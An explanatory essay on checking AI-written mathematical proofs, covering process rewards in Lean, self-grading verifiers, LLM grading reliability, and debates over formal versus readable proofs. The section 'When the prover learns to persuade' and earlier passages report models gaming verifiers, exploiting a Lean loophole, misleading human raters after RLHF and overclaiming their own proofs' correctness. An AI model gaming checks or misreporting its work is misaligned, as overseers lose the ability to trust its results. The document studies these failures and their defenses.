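By 2023, training with step labels had clearly outperformed training with answer labels on harder competition problems, but it required 800,000 human judgments of single steps. A proof assistant can supply such judgments automatically if the model writes formal proofs. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the model gets a reward for the whole proof and another for each tactic (a single command in a Lean proof). If the fifth of eight tactics fails, tactics five to eight count as wrong, since the later ones build on the error.

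Developers usually rely on a learned model to judge the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model in training can raise its score by exploiting quirks in this judge, without reasoning any better.

### Models that grade their own proofs

Recent systems go further and have a model grade entire proofs, including its own. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts gave each sample proof a grade of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound with minor errors, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. A verifier then learned to predict the grade, with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$ for predicting $s'$ when the expert gave $s$.

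This reward doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons, so the verifier could earn the full reward for failing a bad proof even if it cited a flaw that wasn't there. The team therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier, without making the grades less accurate.

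A verifier can become hard to follow for the same reason a solver does. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), a verifier rewarded only for its verdict began to repeat phrases, interrupt itself and give abrupt verdicts with little justification, though it was sometimes still right. The remedy was another model that checks only for odd writing and leaves the mathematics to the verifier.

The model that writes proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* must also grade its own work. Early on it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward was

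$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ the model's own grade, and $m$ the meta-verifier's grade for its self-criticism. A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, and up to 0.24 if the model correctly says what is wrong. A complete proof that the model recognizes as complete earns 1.

Using a large amount of computing power, the system kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 checks in a row or the system reached its limit on rounds. Human experts marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The experts' marks are important evidence because, in the last two rounds of training, the verifier learned from grades that models produced without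 human help.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop of writing, checking and revising to score 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses the same kind of loop on research problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved 6 of 10 problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published.

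Self-grading is still weak because the checker is likely to make the same mistakes as the producer. *QED* (2026) found that a model tended to approve its own arguments, even when it checked them in a separate session that couldn't see how it had written them. Some systems now divide the checking between agents. In OSVerify, described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one agent points out possible errors and another decides whether they are real.

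Where a sound checker exists, it can give better feedback. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) had models prove that two programs always behave the same way, and used an automated checker to test each proof. Letting the models revise their proofs using the checker's error messages raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4 to 79.7 percent. The checker also caught false claims that the models had accepted.

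### How reliably models grade proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, which gave 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement, and that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Two human experts scored 0.76. Every model they compared scored below 0.70, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those, the best score was 0.53.

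Most of the errors favored the producer. When the researchers asked each model 16 times and took its most common grade, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.15 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.38 too many, though DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.62 too few. Gemini's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it had to argue for each of the eight possible grades and then compare them. That method needs a correct solution to compare with, which nobody has for an open problem. Stronger models have since come out, so the figures describe these graders better than they describe the best ones available now.

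Deciding only whether a proof passes is easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a marking guide to judge by, and found that their joint verdicts agreed with human graders about as well as those of much more expensive models. But even when all three passed a proof, the human graders had passed it only 85.5 percent of the time.

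How strictly a model grades proofs also depends on its instructions. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), one prompt made a model accept most good proofs but also many bad ones, and another made it reject most bad proofs but also many good ones. Further training improved its grading, but the paper suggests that the model may have mainly learned to recognize bad style, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better.

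### Testing single steps in Lean

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's judgment with Lean to find the first wrong step in a proof written in ordinary language. Since a Lean proof of the whole theorem may not follow the written steps, the system works on small pieces:

1. A model splits the proof into single inferences. For each, it records what the proof has assumed or established so far and what it still has to show.
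2. The model scores every inference for how suspicious it looks. The system then examines the earliest suspicious one and some of those just before it.
3. It writes down exactly what each inference must establish, such as that a list of cases leaves nothing out.
4. It translates that claim into Lean and scores the translation for matching the original.
5. If the translation matches well enough, Lean tries to prove the claim when it looks right, or its negation when it looks wrong. A simpler program handles plain arithmetic.
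6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a model weighs everything the system has found.

The matching score in step 4 is

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{premises}} \cdot S_{\text{conclusion}}} \cdot S_{\text{overall}},$$

with each part between 0 and 1. If the conclusion and overall meaning match perfectly but the premises score only 0.25, then $S = 0.5$. A failure to find a Lean proof counts as inconclusive, since a true claim can be hard to prove.

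The bad proof described earlier, which ChatGPT-6 silently repaired, shows why the small pieces help. If the proof were split this way, its wrong factorization would be a separate claim that Lean could refute.

On 350 olympiad-style proofs, the system based on GPT-5.4 identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, 81.4 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3 percent when it only read the proof. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53.7 to 74.0 percent, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 reading alone. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote all the proofs, so their mistakes may be easier to find than those of current models.

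Loosening the requirements on the Lean translations lowered GPT-5.4's score to 70.9 percent, slightly below its score without Lean. Removing the small pieces lowered it to 60.9 percent. A formal proof of the wrong claim can therefore be worse than no formal proof. The system's weak point is that a model, not Lean, decides whether a translation matches the original.

### When the prover learns to persuade

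The main objection to all this training is that a model rewarded for convincing a checker may learn to be convincing instead of correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with human checkers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. After RLHF, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers weren't necessarily more correct. The share of answers that people misjudged rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on one set of questions, and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming tasks.

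The same thing can happen when the checker is a program. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, and some disguised such a list as a general rule. GPT-5 mini never did this at its lowest reasoning setting but did it 84 times at its highest.

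Helff and colleagues defended against this by renaming the trains and applying the model's rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but one that lists the trains' names fails. They then trained two identical models, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the checker that renamed the trains. The first used the shortcut increasingly often, while the second hardly used it.

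Even when Lean supplies the reward, developers need to guard against cheating. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of accepted proofs rose sharply around the 80th step. The model was exploiting a rule that let it add its own commands and definitions around the theorem. After the developers closed the loophole and resumed training from that step, the cheating largely stopped.

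Gaps are harder to close in a checker that judges ordinary language. The sneaky prover is meant to find them during training, and it does make the verifier harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues later trained new provers just to attack their verifiers. After the first round of the game, none of these provers fooled a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps, but smaller verifiers remained vulnerable for longer. The researchers say these attacks were far from complete.

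This defense also relies on known answers. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for its verifier's score, without checking the answers, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20 percent in the early rounds. They could retrain the verifier because they had an answer key that showed which convincing solutions were wrong. For open problems, developers have to hope that what the verifier learned on solved problems carries over.

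## Deciding what to require before accepting a result

Before relying on a machine's answer, a person can ask for an independent check, reasoning that people can follow, or both. They can also ask for neither and trust the source's record. Mathematicians faced this choice repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, because important results varied widely in how far they had been checked and explained.

### Four results in different states

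| Result | Argument written for people? | Lean code? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularities in the Euler equations for fluids without friction | Yes | Yes | Mathematicians could read it at once |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | No | Yes | The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for it in a day |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis (Masullo) | Yes, 940 pages | No | Readers reported problems within about eight hours |
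| Three papers in OpenAI's October release | Yes | No | OpenAI withdrew them within a day |

Alpöge also worked on the result in the first row, with Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, and they had a lot of help from AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks that day's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The Euler proof is the most digested, followed by a Navier–Stokes proof whose strategy is clear but whose paper still needs to be written properly, and then the Riemann proof.

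Masullo's draft proof was unfinished. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explained that he was releasing it a year earlier than planned, before it had been polished, so that people could check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, according to the Taiwanese news report *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026). The mathematician John Baez found that Chapter 13, which should derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Masullo said that the manuscript was nowhere near ready to submit, and Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad as saying that it was "undergoing major revision". The draft is therefore a poor test of whether people or machines write better proofs, but it shows that strangers can find faults in a readable argument very quickly. It is less clear how serious the faults are, since AI models often raise grave objections to errors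 that are easy to fix.

Three of OpenAI's papers failed because of a wrong sign. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew them less than 24 hours after posting them. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that the error carried over into two other proofs that depended on it. Buzzard notes on Xena that none of the three papers came with Lean code.

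### The case for asking only for a check

If a check is sound, an answer that passes it is right, whether or not anyone can follow the derivation. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that people already use neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess, although nobody can find a chess idea in the weights. He also quotes David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The definition doesn't require a reader, so Alpöge's 17 million lines qualify. The comparison with chess is weaker, because users trust a chess program for its record of winning games, which doesn't verify any particular move.

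Many uses of a theorem require only that it be true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to work if the Riemann hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Someone who wants that guarantee needs to read Alpöge's statement about those functions, because the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched only for the original hypothesis, but they don't need to understand his proof.

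Readable proofs are often wrong. Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports an AI search for counterexamples to claims in 656 mathematics preprints posted before August 2026. The search found a counterexample in 64 percent of them. Most of the errors were small, such as a missing condition that any reader would supply, but in about 6 percent of the papers a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 newer preprints, that share was 1.5 percent, or only two papers. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain some of the improvement.

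Peer review doesn't remove all errors either. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, including one of his own from 2023, and he confirmed all five.

A check still depends on somebody understanding the claim. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) therefore proposes that people check the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system check the long, mechanical part. This seems to be the best argument for relying on verification alone, and it requires the statement to be readable but not the proof.

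### The case for readable reasoning

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without understanding its main ideas. AI has now separated them. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution to a mathematical problem needs both, and that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations supplied only an answer.

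De Toffoli and Duede say that a Lean proof secures certainty, and they regard the opposite failure, publishing a result without a complete proof, as at least as serious. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that a major theorem by William Thurston, published without complete proofs, had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration." De Toffoli and Duede's argument is therefore about what should count as solving a problem. Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can agree with them and still rely on a Lean check.

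One benefit of readable reasoning is that it helps people find the scope of a result. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, discuss Leonhard Euler's formula from about 1750 for solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2.$$

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a square picture frame with mitered corners gives $16 - 32 + 16 = 0$, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids Euler's formula, $V - E + F = 2$, covers.

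In a later proof, Augustin-Louis Cauchy removes one face of the solid and flattens the rest onto a table, as if the surface were rubber. A reader who tries this with the picture frame finds that it can't be flattened, and so discovers that the proof assumes the solid can be.

DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula to warn that formal definitions can be wrong. The warning applies just as well to readable proofs, since people read and accepted arguments for the formula while its statement was too broad. A sound Lean kernel would not have accepted a proof until somebody defined the solids in a way that excluded the frame.

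Readable reasoning also makes mistakes easier to correct. When ChatGPT checked Castillo-Ramirez's paper, it named the theorem with the faulty proof and identified the objects the paper had described wrongly, so he knew where to look. A bare report that the theorem had failed a check would have been much less useful.

In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants mathematicians to give more credit for what he calls motivated explanations, which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof usually starts with definitions, and every statement in it has to be correct. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after showing the problem it solves, and may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson admits that nobody will ever build an equivalent of the proof checker Lean for such explanations, because their quality isn't a yes-or-no matter.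 They are therefore a poor test of whether to believe a result, though they may help people learn from it afterwards.

People can get all these benefits after accepting a result. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it.

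Writing up a proof afterwards takes effort, though, and the producer may leave it to others. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, credits OpenAI's papers with some tremendous ideas but calls the papers "atrociously written". Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, have invited volunteers to rewrite them. DeMillo and Lipton object that a company can now produce arguments at almost no cost, while other people have limited attention for sorting them out.

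That is a good reason to make producers write better papers, but a weaker reason to prefer readability to verification, because a formal check saves attention. Conrad spent months on Masullo's draft and still couldn't say whether the method worked, while Alpöge's proof took a day, most of it computer time. Training one model to be both correct and clear can also reduce its accuracy somewhat, though having a second model write the explanation seems to avoid most of that loss.

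### The case for relying on a good record

Reliabilism, the view that a reliable process justifies belief, fits what most people do, since nobody has time to check everything. Track records also help people decide which claims to check. Almost every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis fails, but Alpöge's claim was more worth investigating than most because he had already found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

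OpenAI's release shows that a track record can establish little about a particular result. After the first day, 719 of the 722 papers, or 99.6 percent, had not been withdrawn. A reader who relied on that figure would have had no warning about the three that were. The figure also reflects only the errors that somebody found within a day.

The withdrawal rate also depends on how the papers are grouped. About 45 percent came with Lean code and none of those was withdrawn, so the rate for the others was 3 in about 400. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Any output belongs to many processes, such as "papers by this company", "papers without Lean code" and "papers on this subject", and reliabilism has no agreed way of choosing among them.

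Records are especially weak evidence when results build on one another, as OpenAI's wrong sign illustrates. The small doubts about each result accumulate. If a theorem depends on 200 earlier results, each independently 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13 percent.

A model's past answers count in its favor only if people have confirmed by other means that those answers were right, which is hardest to do on the problems where they most want its help.

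### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he says that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he doesn't think he knows a theorem until he has studied it and convinced himself. His example, borrowed from the mathematician David Bessis, is that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points. Someone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets the circle three times, and will see why it is true when they fail. Reading that Lean has accepted a proof doesn't show them why the theorem is true.

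One reply is that anyone can rerun the check. Nobody had yet tested some of the papers in OpenAI's release, but Buzzard says nothing was stopping people from doing so. A person with the Lean code can repeat the whole test instead of relying on an authority's word.

Few people have a big enough machine to rerun the checks on the largest proofs, and most people who believe the Riemann proof are trusting the dozens who ran them. Even someone who reruns the checks still relies on the kernel and doesn't learn why the theorem is true. So the reply addresses the charge of relying on authority but not Friedman's complaint about understanding.

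His standard would also rule out most of what mathematicians believe about readable proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, value proofs because they give reasons that don't depend on anyone's testimony, since in principle a person can check a proof alone. They concede that in practice mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields. Vakil's announcement, for example, vouched for Masullo's draft by citing his "great faith in Brian's judgement", meaning Conrad's. Calegari objected that the post also seemed to carry the endorsement of the American Mathematical Society, because Vakil is its president. That day, the public had to take an expert's word for the readable proof, although they could run a program on the unreadable one.

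### The debates of 1979

Most of these arguments are older than Lean. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which argued that a proof doesn't produce belief on its own. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, criticizing it, explaining it to one another and using it elsewhere. Formal proofs of program correctness were so long and dull that nobody would do any of this, so DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis expected them to fail.

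The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't decide which. He was right about truth, but the paper was mainly about when people have good reason to believe something. Its argument had some force in 1979, because the programs that checked proofs were themselves unreliable.

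In their new paper, DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's release. They call a machine-checked proof a poor source of information because it transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. They propose that AI companies pick one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody to explain it and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance isn't evidence that a result is correct, but a speaker whose results keep turning out to be wrong loses credibility. The talk would test whether somebody understands the result, so a speaker who understood Masullo's draft very well could pass even though the draft has gaps.

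Lean's kernel checks the proof itself, whatever wrote it, so they are wrong that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the AI model that generated it. They are also wrong to predict that formal provers will never certify a truly interesting theorem as correct. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis two days after the November 18, 2026 date on their paper.

Their warning about a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one undetected flaw in a shared library or kernel undermines every result that depends on it, is more convincing. Running several kernels reduces this danger, and because Lean stores complete proofs, people can recheck old results after fixing a bug.

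The social process that the 1979 paper described continues, but more of it now concerns the checkers, as the public checks on Alpöge's code and the repair of the Collatz bug show.

In a paper on the Four Color Theorem, also published in 1979, Tymoczko argued that the computer made belief in the theorem empirical and that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over from beginning to end. The philosopher Paul Teller answered that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it one, so a computer simply extends their ability to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians already rely on empirical facts whenever they trust a long hand calculation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had the proof assistant Coq check a complete proof of the theorem, including the cases. Hardly anyone doubts the theorem, although nobody can survey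 that proof either.

The Riemann proof is a harder case for Tymoczko's critics. Burge's defense of the Four Color Theorem relied on Appel and Haken understanding the reasoning, but nobody understood Alpöge's argument when the kernels accepted it. People did understand the theorem's statement and the rules the kernels apply, which is enough for Teller's reply to still work but not for Burge's.

### What institutions now require

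STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has added a requirement for 2027 that every submission include a video in which an author explains the work, as a test of understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is needed because AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and such authors would give poor talks and couldn't answer basic questions.

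STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute video in which a human author presents the paper on screen. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. According to the policy document, reviewers still mainly evaluate the paper, but the instructions let them reject it for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper with a correct and important theorem could therefore be rejected because nobody can present it well.

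That makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks, but it is little help in deciding whether to believe the theorem. The organizers' other problem is the number of submissions. They had expected perhaps 1,200 to 1,600, and STOC lists 1,665. Watching each video once would take at least 555 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch any of them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute asks for both correctness and understanding before it awards a million-dollar Millennium Prize. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must broadly accept the solution. A committee of experts then decides. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

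The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and says that reaching the required "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it wrote the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but says that their principles still hold. Waiting for that understanding is reasonable for a prize, since nothing depends on awarding it quickly, but a programmer who wants to use Miller's test has no such reason to wait.

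The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 86 gives people who are significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

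None of this requires a faithful account of how the system derived its output. Providers also assess their own compliance for most of the uses on the Act's list, which limits independent verification. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts.

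### Choosing what to require

How much checking a result needs depends on how much damage an error would do. *Automation and Validation* (2025) contrasts a bad product recommendation, which may lose a sale, with an occasional mistake by a system that prevents aircraft collisions, which could be catastrophic. It describes formal proofs as extremely tedious and expensive to write, and therefore worthwhile only when errors would do great damage. AI has since made them much cheaper, so they are worth considering for more ordinary work.

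A simple calculation helps. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $q$ the chance that the check would catch the error, $L$ the loss that catching it now would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the check. The check is worth running if

$$p \, q \, L > c.$$

Suppose a software patch has a 5 percent chance of being faulty, and an extra review costs $60 and catches 80 percent of faults. If a fault would cost $2,000, the review saves $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 2{,}000 = 80$ dollars on average and is worth doing. If users would notice the fault at once and the team could undo the patch for $500, the review saves only $20, which is less than it costs. If the fault would let strangers into customers' accounts and cost a million dollars, the review saves $40,000.

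These numbers are usually guesses, but the calculation shows which facts matter. A user can work through them in this order:

1. Write down exactly what the output claims, and have somebody who didn't produce it read the claim. Every other check depends on this one.
2. Look for a sound check. If it is cheap, run it however good the source's record is.
3. If there isn't one, ask how an error would come to light. If it would show up soon and be easy to undo, tests and a trial period may be enough. If it might stay hidden, ask for reasoning that a reader can test step by step, and for a second check of a different kind.
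4. Ask whether anyone will use the method again. If so, ask for a proof that the method works, or for tests on cases where a shortcut would fail.
5. Use the source's record to estimate $p$, and so to decide how much checking to pay for.

A **mathematical theorem** with Lean code is the easiest case. People mainly have to read the statement, and a computer does the rest. The check is worth running even when the source is nearly always right, because an error could stay hidden for years while other results come to depend on it. People who want to use the method elsewhere also need a readable proof, but they can accept the theorem while they wait for one. If a theorem comes only with a written proof, experts have to check it, using AI models to help find mistakes. Until they have, others should treat the theorem as provisional and say so when they build on it.

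Tests take little effort to run and are worth running on every software patch, but a patch can pass them and still be wrong. The other checks it needs depend on what it changes. A wrong color on a web page is obvious and can be fixed in minutes, but a security hole in the login code may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. A patch to the login code therefore needs tests written from the specification, a deliberate search for holes, and perhaps a formal proof of the most important property, such as that nobody gets in without valid credentials. Even a patch that passes its tests should be readable, because somebody will have to change the code later. Readability matters much more than the model's account of how it wrote the patch.

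A **medical recommendation** is the hardest of the three, and it helps to split it into parts. Suppose an AI system recommends 930 milligrams of a drug for a patient who weighs 62 kilograms. Its explanation has three parts: the standard dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the drug doesn't interact with anything the patient takes, and it should help. The doctor can check the first part by looking up the standard dose and multiplying 62 by 15, and the second by comparing the patient's list of medicines with a reference work. The explanation is worth reading here because it contains claims that the doctor can check.

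The doctor can't confirm by reading that the drug will help this patient, and even the outcome may not show whether it did, since patients sometimes recover without treatment or get worse in spite of it. For this part, the doctor has to rely on a record of trials, both of the drug and of the system's advice. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes about 3,000 patients with no serious harm from the advice to show with 95 percent confidence that it causes such harm in fewer than one patient in a thousand.

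The record also has to come from similar patients. The system may have learned a clue that works only at the hospitals where its developers tested it, as the pneumonia networks did, and its written reasons may not mention the clue. A hospital should test the system on its own patients before relying on it, and keep comparing its advice with what happens to them. If this patient has failing kidneys and the trials left out such people, the record doesn't apply, and the doctor should decide without the system.
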